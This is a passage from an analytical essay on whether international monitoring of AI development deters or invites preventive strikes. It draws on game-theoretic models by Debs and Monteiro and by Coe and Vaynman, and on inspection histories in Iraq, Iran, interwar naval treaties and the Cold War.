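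Kaplan also objects that once the measure became a limit, companies could change the number by adjusting how they train or test a model, or might shift their effort toward reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. And because each company measures loss with its own code, outsiders can compare two companies' trends but not their figures.

Pachocki and Kaplan work in the same country, want a shared measure, and published figures that companies normally keep secret. A Chinese or American official trying to assess the other country's models would usually have none of these advantages.

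Ordinary tests become less useful as AI models improve. On MMLU, a well-known test of general knowledge, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and the company's GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%. A test that every new model passes cannot rank those models. It also cannot show that a model is too weak to be dangerous, which is the assurance a nervous rival most wants. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on LessWrong, warns that few tests can still show this and suggests using unsolved research problems instead. Even a good test measures only the model that the developer hands over, and the developer may have a better one.

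### Whether the use is military or civilian

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe offer the most developed argument that monitoring cannot show what AI is for. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), they note that nearly every military technology has civilian counterparts and ask why states have managed to limit only some of these technologies. They think two properties of a technology matter.

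Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether military and civilian versions follow separate paths of development, how states deploy them, and how quickly one can become the other. When the two uses look alike, inspectors need more access. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. When its use is widespread, inspectors checking one item may learn about many others.

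Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 weapon technologies, some of which changed category over time. Warships are easy to recognize but widely used, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 relied on each state's own intelligence rather than inspections. Nuclear technology is less widely used, but its military use is harder to recognize because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. This makes close inspection necessary, but the nuclear industry is so separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces that inspectors learn little about anything else.

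A technology can become easier to control over time, as long-range rockets did. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s both countries had put missiles in hardened silos, while space rockets still stood on open pads. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

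Satellites, by contrast, became harder to bring under arms control. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock with it to destroy it, and from the 1970s armed forces and businesses came to depend on satellites for many tasks. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. Satellites had entered what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone", where military and civilian uses look alike and are so widespread that any inspection close enough to tell them apart would reveal too much. Of the five technologies they place there, only biotechnology is subject to an arms control agreement, and that agreement has serious verification problems.

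They expect AI to fall in the dead zone as well. The same software can plan commercial deliveries or supply an army, and any difference between the two uses lies in code that neither companies nor militaries want to show foreigners.

The prediction goes beyond Vaynman and Volpe's evidence. They left out technologies that merely improve other weapons, such as electricity, yet their chapter in the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues compares AI to electricity because it also improves other weapons. They also assume that effective verification would probably have to expose algorithms and training data. Baker and colleagues' guarded clusters are meant to avoid this. If they worked, inspectors could examine a system closely while taking away very little information, and AI might move out of the dead zone. Nobody has yet shown that the clusters would withstand a capable state.

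The argument also applies better to some fears than to others. A state worried about autonomous weapons needs to know whether software is military. But if it fears that only its rival will have AI that outperforms people, it has reason to fear a commercial laboratory too, since the rival's government could take over the model later. Knowing that a data center serves only civilian customers today would not reassure it much. This is the commitment problem again, because even if an investing state's present intentions were visible, it could not show what it will want once it is stronger.

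### A cartel to keep military AI recognizable

Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI easier to recognize. Their precedent is missile silos, which were built to protect missiles from attack but also distinguished them from space rockets. States could similarly require military AI to carry a cryptographic mark, run on special chips or isolated networks, or explain its decisions in a form people can check.

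They doubt that one dominant state could impose such rules, because too many countries and companies can build AI, and they think an agreement between only the United States and China would be too narrow. They propose a cartel of the leading states and firms, modelled on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports and restrict what other countries can buy. Members of the AI cartel would set standards and audit one another. Outsiders would have to adopt the same standards to receive military AI or security guarantees.

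States would gain from monitoring because visible military strength deters enemies better than hidden strength, and because they could still negotiate limits later. Firms have joined comparable schemes for commercial reasons. Certified wood, for example, sells at a higher price, and American chemical companies supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets might have cost them $600 million a year. In the diamond trade, governments provide customs checks that no company could organize alone.

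A mark identifies only those systems whose owners admit that they are military. Inspectors would have to look inside an unmarked system to show that it is civilian, which is the problem the cartel was supposed to avoid.

Vaynman and Volpe also attach three conditions. A secret lead must not last long or bring a large advantage, being first to AGI must not allow a state to eliminate its adversaries, and the rules must not expose sensitive corporate information. If these conditions fail, the temptation to cheat may be too strong for any agreement. A government that fears a rival's decisive strategic advantage is the least likely to believe that they hold, so the cartel would be most useful among states that already have little reason to attack one another. It might still keep quarrels over drones and other ordinary weapons from adding to that fear.

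### How well AI fits the case for visibility

The argument that visibility brings peace holds only if a rival sees an investment in time and recognizes it for what it is. A rival can usually see a large new data center in time, because it takes many months to build. Satellite images of the site are on sale to anyone, so the investing state also knows roughly what its rival can see. Improving an algorithm or switching existing computers from serving customers to training a secret model requires no construction, so a rival may learn of either only after the new model exists.

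AI only partly meets the recognition requirement. Observers can often tell an AI data center from other buildings, but they cannot tell a dangerous use from a harmless one without the owner's help. If rivals agreed to declare their computing clusters, a hidden cluster would be suspicious in itself, but the declarations would not show what the declared clusters are for.

The premise that investment is a choice is also weaker for algorithms than for buildings. A government can cancel a campus, but it cannot easily stop its researchers from having ideas. (Whether a threat to strike is credible, and whether a strike would work, are questions about force that monitoring alone does not answer.)

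How much these gaps matter depends on what a state can achieve without building anything new. In the worked game, suppose a state can bring about the same power shift either by building, which its rival detects 95% of the time, or by secretly redirecting existing computers, which its rival detects 30% of the time. It will redirect the computers, and the rival will strike in 84% of plays, just as it would if construction were invisible. Now suppose redirecting computers brings only a small shift, which lowers the rival's payoff by 15. A strike would lower it by 20, so the rival tolerates the small shift, and the state doesn't attempt the larger one because construction is so easy to detect. Watching construction can therefore keep the peace only while the shift available without construction is too small to fight over. Judging by McCandlish's figures, that shift seems to be growing.

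## How monitoring can help an attacker

In Debs and Monteiro's model, better monitoring affects only what the rival knows about an investment, not how a war would go. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) drops that assumption. Two states could both save a great deal of money by limiting their weapons, yet they seldom agree to do it. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat. A state could end that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, but Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse because the inspectors would also learn how to fight them.

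### The players and their choices

The investing state may arm, and the rival watches it. They divide benefits worth 1 in each period, for an unlimited number of periods, and each values the next period at δ times the current one. The investing state starts out closed to monitoring, so the rival has only its own intelligence. Each period then goes as follows:

1. The rival either starts a conflict, which ends the game, or offers a division of the benefits.
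2. The investing state chooses whether to open itself to monitoring, and then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also leads to conflict.
3. If it accepted, it decides whether to spend k on arming. The attempt succeeds with probability λ, and everyone learns of a success at once.
4. If the attempt fails, the rival may still detect it. Detection is more likely if the state is open, and there are no false alarms.

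"Conflict" can mean war, a limited strike, sanctions, a plot to overthrow the government or a military buildup by the rival. Coe and Vaynman treat these alike because each requires the rival to sacrifice something to protect its relative power.

Allowing monitoring makes a state's investment easier to detect, but it may also improve the rival's prospects in a conflict and worsen the investing state's. Inspection teams may include spies who recruit sources or identify targets, aerial photographs can expose weaknesses in the armed forces, and readers may be able to infer what a state's own reports leave out. Monitoring AI could reveal a training method that helps the rival's developers catch up. In the model, this would be a loss of security even without an attack.

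In the online appendix to the article, Coe and Vaynman show that a state without an agreement stays closed because openness would weaken it in a conflict, and the rival would then attack or offer it less. The state is not trying to hide its arming, since both sides already know that it will arm. A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore poor evidence of how far a programme has got. In Bas and Coe's earlier model, a rival reads refusal as a sign that success is close. Coe and Vaynman think American officials wrongly made a similar inference about Iraq.

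### What an agreement has to satisfy

Under an agreement, the investing state gives up arming and the rival gives it a larger share of the benefits in return. If monitoring requires the investing state's cooperation, the agreement must meet two requirements.

The transparency requirement is that secret cheating should not pay:

δ[λ + (1 − λ)p]G ≥ δλL − k.

Here p is the probability of detection under the agreed monitoring. G is how much more value the two states have under the agreement than they would if it collapsed. L is how much better off the investing state would be newly armed than caught and punished by its rival. The left side is the most the investing state can lose from one secret attempt, which is the whole value of the agreement multiplied by the chance that the attempt comes to light, through success or detection. The right side is what it can expect to gain from that attempt.

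This sets a minimum for p. The minimum is higher if arming is quick or would shift a lot of power, which is bad news for AI, since better algorithms can turn existing chips into new capabilities without any construction. If the rival's own intelligence reaches the minimum, the two states can make an agreement without inspections. If it doesn't, the investing state has to open up, and then the agreement must also meet the security requirement:

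1 + δR(p) − k + δ[λI₁ + (1 − λ)I₀] ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

R(p) is what the rival could get by starting a conflict while the investing state is open, and it rises as monitoring reveals more. I₁ is what the investing state could get from a conflict once it is newly armed, and I₀ is what it could expect without an agreement if it is still unarmed. The right side is the value of all benefits across all periods.

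The inequality compares that total with what the two states could get by walking out. The rival can wait until the other side has opened up and then attack. The investing state can accept its share for this period, expel the inspectors and start arming. An agreement has to give each of them at least as much as its own way out, and this is impossible if the two ways out are together worth more than there is to divide. (The 1 is the current period, whose benefits the states have already divided by the time either one breaks the agreement.)

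If the periods are short, k and λ are small, and the condition is close to

R(p) + I₀ ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

In the two-state example from the discussion of Fearon, war was worth 48 a year to the rival and 32 to the investing state, out of 100, so war destroyed 20. Suppose the investing state could expect only 32 without an agreement. Inspections could then raise the value of war to the rival by up to 20 and still leave a division that satisfies both states. If the inspectors' knowledge raises that value from 48 to 60, the investing state can offer the rival 60 and keep 40. If it raises the value to 70, no division satisfies both, since 70 and 32 add up to more than 100.

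An agreement therefore needs enough monitoring to meet the transparency requirement without exceeding the security limit, and such a level may not exist. Suppose the rival's own intelligence gives a detection probability of 0.3 and the transparency requirement is 0.6. If each 0.1 increase in detection probability raises the rival's value for war by 4, the security limit is 0.8, and any level between 0.6 and 0.8 works. If each increase raises it by 10, the limit is 0.5, so any monitoring strong enough to prevent cheating would also give the rival a reason to attack.

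Coe and Vaynman find that, without the tradeoff, there is always an agreement both states prefer, however tempting it is to cheat. This holds even for a weapon that one state could build quickly and its rival could counter only slowly. With good enough monitoring, the rival would learn of a violation as soon as it began, and would be no worse placed to respond than if there were no agreement. Meanwhile, both states would save the cost of the arms race.

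Debs and Monteiro found that hidden investment causes wars that full visibility would prevent. Coe and Vaynman change the meaning of that result by asking why a state hides its investment when it could reveal it. They argue that its rival cannot commit to not using what inspectors learn against that state.

Their assumption that openness never improves the watched state's prospects in a conflict looks too strong for AI. They reason that a state would advertise any strength it could prove, with or without inspectors. But a state may be unable to prove that it has backup data centers without showing where they are. If trusted inspectors could confirm that the backups exist and keep their locations secret, openness might discourage an attack.

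### What makes the tradeoff severe

How much military information an inspection exposes depends on what the inspectors are looking for and what else is nearby. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing bomb material with a ban on turning that material into bombs. Producing the material requires reactors or enrichment plants, which are large, slow and few. Building a bomb from it is quick, small-scale work that could be done at any military base and is easily mistaken for conventional explosives testing. To enforce a ban on building bombs, inspectors would have to visit many bases and would see whatever else the armed forces keep there.

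Parts of AI development resemble each of these. A campus that draws hundreds of megawatts is like an enrichment plant. Switching existing chips to a secret training run is more like making the weapon, and inspectors would need much wider access to rule it out. *Verification for International AI Governance* points out that a state can easily prove it has a capability by demonstrating it, but proving that it lacks one may take a lot of varied evidence. An agreement not to do something with AI requires the second kind of proof.

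An inspector will find few military secrets at a site that a civilian firm runs and a free press already covers. American commercial data centers mostly fit this description. Governments could change that by moving AI work onto military bases, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping the two apart because inspections of a base could leak sensitive information. It also recommends data centers that do only AI work, partly because other work that uses a lot of power would make checks based on electricity use less reliable. Both measures should be feasible within one or two years. However, an attacker could destroy a data center that does only AI work without cutting off a hospital's records or a bank's payments, and so might expect less outrage.

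Chip registers raise a similar difficulty because inspectors can check a random sample of chips only if they know where each chip is. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) expects armed forces to resist disclosing locations if they consider the chips crucial to their strength, although businesses may not mind. The authors think that states could reach workable compromises in most cases, and that special hardware could let inspectors monitor chips closely without learning exactly where they are.

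Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, argues that a new sensor may improve espionage along with verification, so better technology does not automatically help. Its effect depends on how much it adds to a state's own intelligence, whether it makes hiding easier or harder, and whether the watched state can see for itself that the information is under control. Sharper satellite pictures may make inspections unnecessary, but the watched state has no say over who studies them.

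### Early warning

Coe and Vaynman use a single term, R(p), for everything that helps the rival in a conflict. Early warning should be treated separately because it can either prevent or prompt a strike.

In the worked game, the rival loses 60 if the feared power shift happens and 20 if it strikes. Suppose a programme is under way that no threat will stop, and the rival does not know whether it will reach the feared level this year. If the rival puts the chance at one in four, its expected loss from waiting is 15, less than the 20 it would lose by striking, so it waits. With perfect early warning, in one case out of four it learns that the programme will reach that level this year, and it strikes because waiting would now mean losing 60.

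But if the rival had put the chance at one in two, waiting would have meant an expected loss of 30, and it would have struck every time. With early warning it strikes only half the time, because in the other half it learns that it can safely wait. Early warning makes strikes more common when the chance is below one in three and less common when it is above. A government that thinks a dangerous breakthrough this year is very unlikely may therefore be calmer without a precise timetable. When a government is already close to attacking on suspicion, both it and the state it suspects have good reason to want one.

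Early warning reduces the rival's average loss on either side of the line, from 15 to 5 in the first example and from 20 to 10 in the second. The investing state therefore can't count on its rival to forgo early warning, even where doing so would keep the peace.

The warning also has to come early enough for a rival to act on it. A rival that needs six months to prepare a strike but expects only three months' notice cannot wait for the notice, so it has to decide based on suspicion, as it would with no warning.

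If the investing state can still change course, a deadline gives the two sides something to bargain over. The deadline may also reassure the rival if it shows that the danger will be brief. Patell and Guest note that a government might expect to catch up with the United States in AI, or to gain some other advantage, and would then need American restraint only until it did. A rival that learns from monitoring that it is six months behind has less reason for alarm than one that learns it is six years behind.

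No timetable solves the commitment problem. Patell and Guest stress that a country's conduct today is weak evidence of how it will behave once it is stronger, because other countries constrain it now and its leaders and their aims may change. With early warning, the rival knows when it will no longer be able to rely on what it has observed.

### Case 1: a cheaper strike without better detection

In the three cases below, knowing what to target reduces the rival's losses from carrying out a strike. The other values come from the worked game, where investing costs 10 and brings in 100, and the investing state loses 50 if it is struck.

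In one example, a rival detects an investment 30% of the time. It then learns enough about the other state's data centers to halve its loss from launching a strike, from 20 to 10, but gets no better at detecting a hidden investment. Before, a strike was worthwhile only if the rival saw at least a one-in-three chance that the other state had invested. Now a one-in-six chance is enough. The other state responds by investing less often, in 22% of plays instead of 42%.

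After finding nothing, the rival strikes just as often as before, about 82% of the time. This is the rate that leaves the investing state indifferent between investing and not investing, so the cost to the rival doesn't affect it. Total strikes therefore hardly change, falling from 84% of plays to 83%. But mistaken strikes, on a state that has invested nothing, rise from about 48% of plays to 64% because there are more such states to hit, and they now make up more than three quarters of all strikes.

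This helps the rival, whose average loss falls from 20 to 10. The shift it fears happens in about 3% of plays instead of 5%. The investing state still loses 41 on average.

Monitoring that makes a strike cheaper may of course improve detection as well. The table shows how much improvement it takes to compensate.

| Detection probability | Cost of a strike to the rival | State invests | Any strike | Strike on a non-investor |
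|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20 | 42% | 84% | 48% |
| 0.3 | 10 | 22% | 83% | 64% |
| 0.4 | 10 | 25% | 78% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 29% | 66% | 43% |
| 0.6 or more | 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The probability of detection has to reach about 0.47 before strikes on non-investors fall back to their original level. A scheme that raised it only to 0.4 would lead to more strikes on non-investors than no scheme, even though total strikes would fall. The rival would strike a given non-investor 75% of the time instead of 82%, but there would be more non-investors. At 0.6, the greater ease of striking no longer matters, because nobody invests and the rival has nothing to suspect.

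Better aim may raise that threshold, however, by allowing a smaller strike that does the investing state less harm. If the harm fell from 50 to 30, the prospect of a strike would deter the state less, and the detection probability needed for peace would rise from 0.6 to about 0.69, so monitoring that had only just met the old threshold would no longer be enough.

### Case 2: a buildout that threats cannot stop

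Suppose the data centers are already running, or are worth so much to the economy that the investing state will not give them up whatever the rival threatens. The rival expects to lose 60 if the buildout continues. If it would lose 80 by striking, it tolerates the buildout. If monitoring reduces that loss to 20, it attacks. Neither state is uncertain about anything, so better detection would not prevent the attack.

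The investing state would rather pay the rival not to attack, and a payment of 40 would be enough. But if it paid up front, the rival could take the money and attack anyway. If it paid in installments, it could stop paying once it had grown stronger.

A cut from 80 to 20 is large. Fear of retaliation is much of what deters a rival from attacking a powerful state, and a list of cooling plants does not reduce that fear. The cut is more plausible if the list lets the rival replace an air raid with sabotage that the victim cannot trace.

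### Case 3: an investment that threats can still prevent

In Case 3, the state has not yet decided whether to invest, and the rival would detect an investment 70% of the time. If the rival would lose 80 by striking, its threat to strike isn't credible, so the state invests, gains 90, and leaves the rival 60 worse off. If the rival would lose only 20 by striking, the threat is credible. Investing would then bring the state an average loss of 15, so it doesn't invest and the rival has no reason to strike. The same knowledge that caused an attack in Case 2 prevents the investment here without an attack.

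The investing state would probably not agree to provide this knowledge. It can expect to gain 90 if the rival lacks the knowledge and nothing if the rival has it. The knowledge makes the rival better off by only 60, so the rival could not make up the state's loss even by handing over its whole gain. Peace of this kind is more likely to come from the rival's spies and satellites than from inspections.

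The result depends on good detection. If the rival detects only 30% of investments, the same cut in the cost of striking, from 80 to 20, takes the game from no strikes to strikes in 84% of plays. The rival would have tolerated the investment at the higher cost but now attacks on suspicion. A rival that learns to strike before it learns to detect investments is therefore more dangerous than one that learns to detect them first.

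Whether monitoring promotes peace in this game depends on how much it improves detection compared with targeting, and on whether the investing state can still be dissuaded from investing. The second condition may change during monitoring. A threat or an offer might still stop a new campus while builders are clearing the ground, as in Case 3. Less than two years later, the computers are running, the owner has spent the money, and the situation looks like Case 2. Information about the plans for a site is therefore more likely to keep the peace than equally detailed information about the finished buildings.

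Deterrence can sometimes work even after a data center is finished, though, because the owner still decides what to run on it. If the rival fears a particular kind of training run and would otherwise leave the building alone, a threat can affect what the owner chooses to run. But this only helps if the rival can tell what the chips are doing, which it can't do from a satellite.

### Are data centers too large to hide?

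Inspections may seem to add no risk if the rival already knows where the data centers are, since inspectors cannot give away the location of a building that anyone can see from space. *Verification for International AI Governance* grants that the transparency-security tradeoff disappears if the rival's own intelligence has already revealed everything that inspectors might let slip.

At the largest sites, inspectors who count chips and check what they are used for could improve detection a great deal while adding little to what a bomber needs. Epoch AI already tracks many of these sites from public sources. Attackers have not needed inspectors' help to find data centers in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine, where attacks had become common enough by October 2026 for Hall (2026), in *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets*, to describe them as a new front in war.

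Still, an attacker would want to know more than the address, including which hall holds the chips for the training run it fears, which equipment has no spare, how long a repair would take and whether the owner keeps copies of the model elsewhere. Satellite images show few of these details, but an inspector walking through the building might learn several. A saboteur would also want to know how the guards work, and a hacker would want to know how the machines are connected. *Verification for International AI Governance* notes that the location of hardware could help someone plan a cyberattack even when the two states are not at war.

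The objection is much weaker for small or well-hidden sites. Baker and colleagues expect inspectors to struggle to find data centers that are underwater or otherwise concealed, and to struggle with AI training spread over many small clusters. They think whistleblowers and records of each chip's successive owners could still work in these cases. If so, the rival would learn the locations of sites its satellites had missed, and monitoring would help with targeting most at the same sites where it most improves detection.

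A rival's list of data center addresses becomes more useful to it once somebody confirms that the list is complete. Suppose that in Case 2 a strike would cost the rival 40. The rival knows where every large data center is, but thinks there is an even chance of a hidden backup that would let the programme continue. A strike would then save it 30 on average, so it holds back. Inspectors now report, correctly, that there is no backup. An arms control agreement would require exactly this kind of report, and the report contains no locations, but the rival now knows that a strike would save it the full 60, which is more than the strike would cost.

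## What happened when weapons programmes were inspected

Governments usually send inspectors where they already suspect a weapons programme, so the historical cases are weak evidence of what inspections cause. They still show what attackers knew and what states feared inspectors would find out.

### Iraq from 1991 to 1998

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and set up an inspectorate, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), to check that Iraq complied. Coe and Vaynman recount that Iraq had come very close to a nuclear weapon before the war while hiding its progress from the United States. For years after the war, it concealed parts of that programme and most of its work on biological weapons. Outsiders discovered this only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute.

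By 1996 Iraq had suspended these programmes, but it kept obstructing the inspectors. Drawing on the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman think Saddam was protecting himself. The United States was helping his domestic opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Inspectors had good reason to search the presidential palaces, which were large and numerous enough to hide serious weapons work, but Saddam lived in them. They also needed to question the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and guarding Saddam.

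In captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sensitive sites. A state with weapons to hide could have done the same, and senior American officials interpreted the obstruction that way. Fear for the regime is the better explanation only because Iraq was later found to have had no such weapons. Koblentz found no evidence for the common belief that Saddam wanted Iran to think he still had the weapons, and a good deal of evidence against it.

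In December 1998 UNSCOM reported that Iraq was not cooperating and withdrew its staff, and American and British forces bombed Iraq for four days. It is uncertain how much the choice of targets relied on intelligence from the inspections. The journalist William Arkin reported in the Washington Post the next month that about half of the roughly 100 targets belonged to Saddam's leadership and security apparatus. He argued that the inspections had given the planners an intelligence windfall. Coe and Vaynman describe the infiltration of the inspection teams but do not trace any target to an inspector's findings.

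Iraq in these years is strong evidence that a state may refuse inspections it could pass. It is weaker evidence that inspections cause strikes, because the United States already wanted Saddam out of power and had other sources of intelligence.

### The invasion of 2003

Debs and Monteiro use the 2003 invasion of Iraq as their example of a war against a state that was not arming. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. According to Coe and Vaynman, this conclusion rested almost entirely on presumption. Iraq had hidden its work so well in the past that the lack of direct evidence did not surprise the analysts. After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group established that Iraq had no such weapons and had suspended its programmes years before. It also found that Iraq planned to restart them once sanctions ended, so the United States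 had some reason to fear what Iraq would do later.

The months before the war are harder to fit into the model. Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no revived programme, but the United States invaded in March 2003 anyway. Whether the invasion was rational depends partly on how likely the inspectors were to find a programme if there was one. An official who initially thought there was a 50% chance that Iraq had a programme should lower that estimate to 17% if inspectors found nothing and would have detected a programme 80% of the time. If they would have detected it 30% of the time, the estimate should fall only to 41%, and the official could reasonably stay worried.

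The political scientist David Lake, who responded to Debs and Monteiro on the blog Duck of Minerva, doubts that either government reasoned this carefully. He had argued in an earlier article that theories of rational bargaining explain only part of the Iraq War, because both governments clung to mistaken beliefs and the Americans gave too little thought to the cost of governing Iraq afterward. American officials also cited as evidence aluminum tubes that Iraq had in fact bought for rockets, and Debs and Monteiro's model does not include such false alarms. If Lake is right, better monitoring would have done less good than the model predicts, since better reports do not reassure leaders who discount what inspectors tell them.

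Debs and Monteiro hold that inspectors could not have proved that Iraq was not arming. Coe and Vaynman reply that enough inspectors could have watched every possible site continuously, at a small fraction of the cost of the war. They point out that the Iraq Survey Group settled the question at modest cost, despite an insurgency. But the Survey Group worked in an occupied country whose government had fallen, and Saddam would not have felt safe granting that much access. On Coe and Vaynman's account, his fear of what inspectors would expose kept the United States uncertain, which contributed to the war. So both arguments about monitoring help explain the Iraq case.

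### Iran

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its nuclear programme. It could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog raises ‘proliferation’ fears over Iran sites*, while a bomb needs about 90%. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) closely monitored Iran's reactors and centrifuge plants, but did not routinely monitor the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives. Coe and Vaynman think limiting access to those bases made sense for Iran, because easy access might have given the United States targets for a future war. They cite political scientist Austin Long's 2015 article "If You Really Want to Bomb Iran, Take the Deal".

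Nobody bombed Iran's nuclear sites while the 2015 nuclear agreement was in full effect. This is only weak evidence that openness prevents attacks, because the agreement also kept the programme small, which gave Iran's rivals less to fear.

The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018. Iran later stopped carrying out its side and removed the IAEA's additional monitoring equipment. As a result, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency lost "continuity of knowledge" about matters such as centrifuge production. Inspectors could no longer be sure that nothing had gone missing between checks. But they still visited the declared enrichment plants and could estimate how much uranium those plants had produced. Their last estimate, for 13 June 2025, was 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief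 Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026).

By then Iran's rivals knew that it had a large stock of uranium close to weapons grade and which plants were making it, but not whether it was also building centrifuges for a plant they had never seen. This was dangerous on either theory, because they could see Iran approaching success and still had grounds to suspect a hidden programme.

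The crisis came within two weeks of the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), which concluded on 31 May 2025 that three sites had been part of an undeclared nuclear programme until the early 2000s. The Jakarta Post's *IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* (2025) noted that many of the findings were old but that the agency now stated them more firmly, and that some of the secret work was relevant to making weapons. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* found clear evidence of past violations but none of a current illicit programme. Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna replied in its *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General* that nobody had shown any diversion of material to military purposes.

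On 12 June the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment site and better centrifuges for its plant at Fordow, the German broadcaster DW reported. The same day, Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan to the IAEA, which planned to inspect it on 13 June. Bombing began that day and made the visit impossible, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In a 12-day campaign, Israel and the United States destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants they knew to be operating.

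This sequence is well documented, but it does not show that the board's finding caused the attack. A campaign of that size takes far longer than one night to prepare, so the vote can at most have affected its timing or made it easier to justify. According to the text DW quoted, the board found Iran in breach for failing since 2019 to cooperate fully with the agency's inquiries into undeclared nuclear material and activities. Iran's growing stock of uranium enriched to 60%, which inspectors had been measuring, was a more immediate reason for alarm. Israel also said it had evidence of secret work on a bomb, although American intelligence agencies had judged earlier that year that Iran was not building one. The 2025 strikes look more like the attack Bas and Coe describe, on a programme visibly close to success, than like the 2003 attack, which was based on suspicion.

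Iran says the inspections helped its attackers. Its most serious accusation, that the IAEA passed secrets to Israel, remains unproven. But the inspections could have helped without a leak, because the agency's regular reports described Iran's plants and the material in them, and the attackers could read those reports. An Iranian opposition group, not the inspectors, revealed the plant at Natanz in 2002, and Western leaders exposed Fordow in 2009, before inspectors had visited it. Israel also killed Iranian scientists and commanders at home, which required intelligence that nobody could get by inspecting a centrifuge plant. The attackers may have learned more about what the plants contained from the inspections, but how much this improved the strikes is unknown.

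The attack left Iran's rivals knowing less about its nuclear programme. Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites. In 2025 it agreed on how inspections would resume, but it cancelled the agreement after the IAEA's board passed another critical resolution (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). In the quarter before the board's November 2026 meeting, the agency inspected only the undamaged power station at Bushehr (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Iran has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium. The IAEA does not know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, though Reuters reports that diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network that the attackers bombed.

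The United States, Britain, France and Germany say that no technical obstacle prevents inspectors from returning. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, rejected unlimited inspections under the threat of further attack. According to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, Najafi said that blaming Iran for the interruption confuses the victim with the aggressor. EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026) reports that Iran has also objected to an American offer of rewards for information about its nuclear programme. The offer gives Iran more reason to worry about what anyone who sees its sites might do with the information.

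Keeping inspectors out has not protected Iran from attack. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that another war began on 28 February 2026 and that attackers again hit nuclear facilities. By then the bombed sites had gone more than eight months without an inspection. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a preventive war at least gives the attacker a period in which it need not worry. The war of 2025 damaged the programme, but it also ended the monitoring that would have shown the attackers how long that period would last.

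### Limits on arms between the world wars

The great powers limited their largest warships by treaty in 1922 and 1930 without inspections, but could not agree to limit armies or air forces. Coe and Vaynman's archival evidence shows why officials treated these forces differently. A battleship took years to build, in a shipyard that spies and reporters could watch. The British Admiralty was certain it would hear of a new one. A navy could slightly exceed the tonnage limits unnoticed, but the Admiralty thought this mattered little.

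Armies and air forces could expand much faster by drawing on civilian resources. Conscription gave France many trained men it could call up in a crisis, and airliner factories could switch to building bombers. American officials ruled out direct limits on military aircraft because they could not distinguish military from civilian industry.

Inspections could have closed the gap. The victors of the First World War had supervised German disarmament on the spot, and both Britain and France thought the method worked. Britain would not accept inspections at home, because inspectors would have found stocks of war material that had "dwindled to a dangerously low level". Ministers also feared that the French would see how little Britain's 1925 promise to help defend them against Germany was worth. The United States feared that Japan would learn too much about American defenses in the Philippines.

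Coe and Vaynman found little sign in the negotiation records that states were trying, as historians have suggested, to limit offensive weapons and keep defensive ones. Each government tended to call its own favorite weapons defensive. Their evidence supports the claim that the transparency-security tradeoff blocks agreements. It shows that officials feared the weakness inspections would reveal, but not that inspections would have led to an attack.

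Germany then rearmed openly from 1935, and Britain and France neither deterred it nor attacked to stop it. This is a problem for both arguments about monitoring. Britain and France knew about the rearmament but did not make a credible threat, and without one their knowledge made little difference.

### The superpowers

American and Soviet officials understood the tradeoff early in the Cold War. In a 1951 estimate, the CIA warned that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but also expose more American secrets. It expected the Soviet Union to gain heavily from what it learned incidentally through inspections of atomic research, while the United States would learn more about general conditions in a closed country. The Soviet Union described the same problem in a 1959 proposal at the United Nations. Because inspections had to begin before disarmament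 was complete, an enemy could use the information against the forces a state still had.

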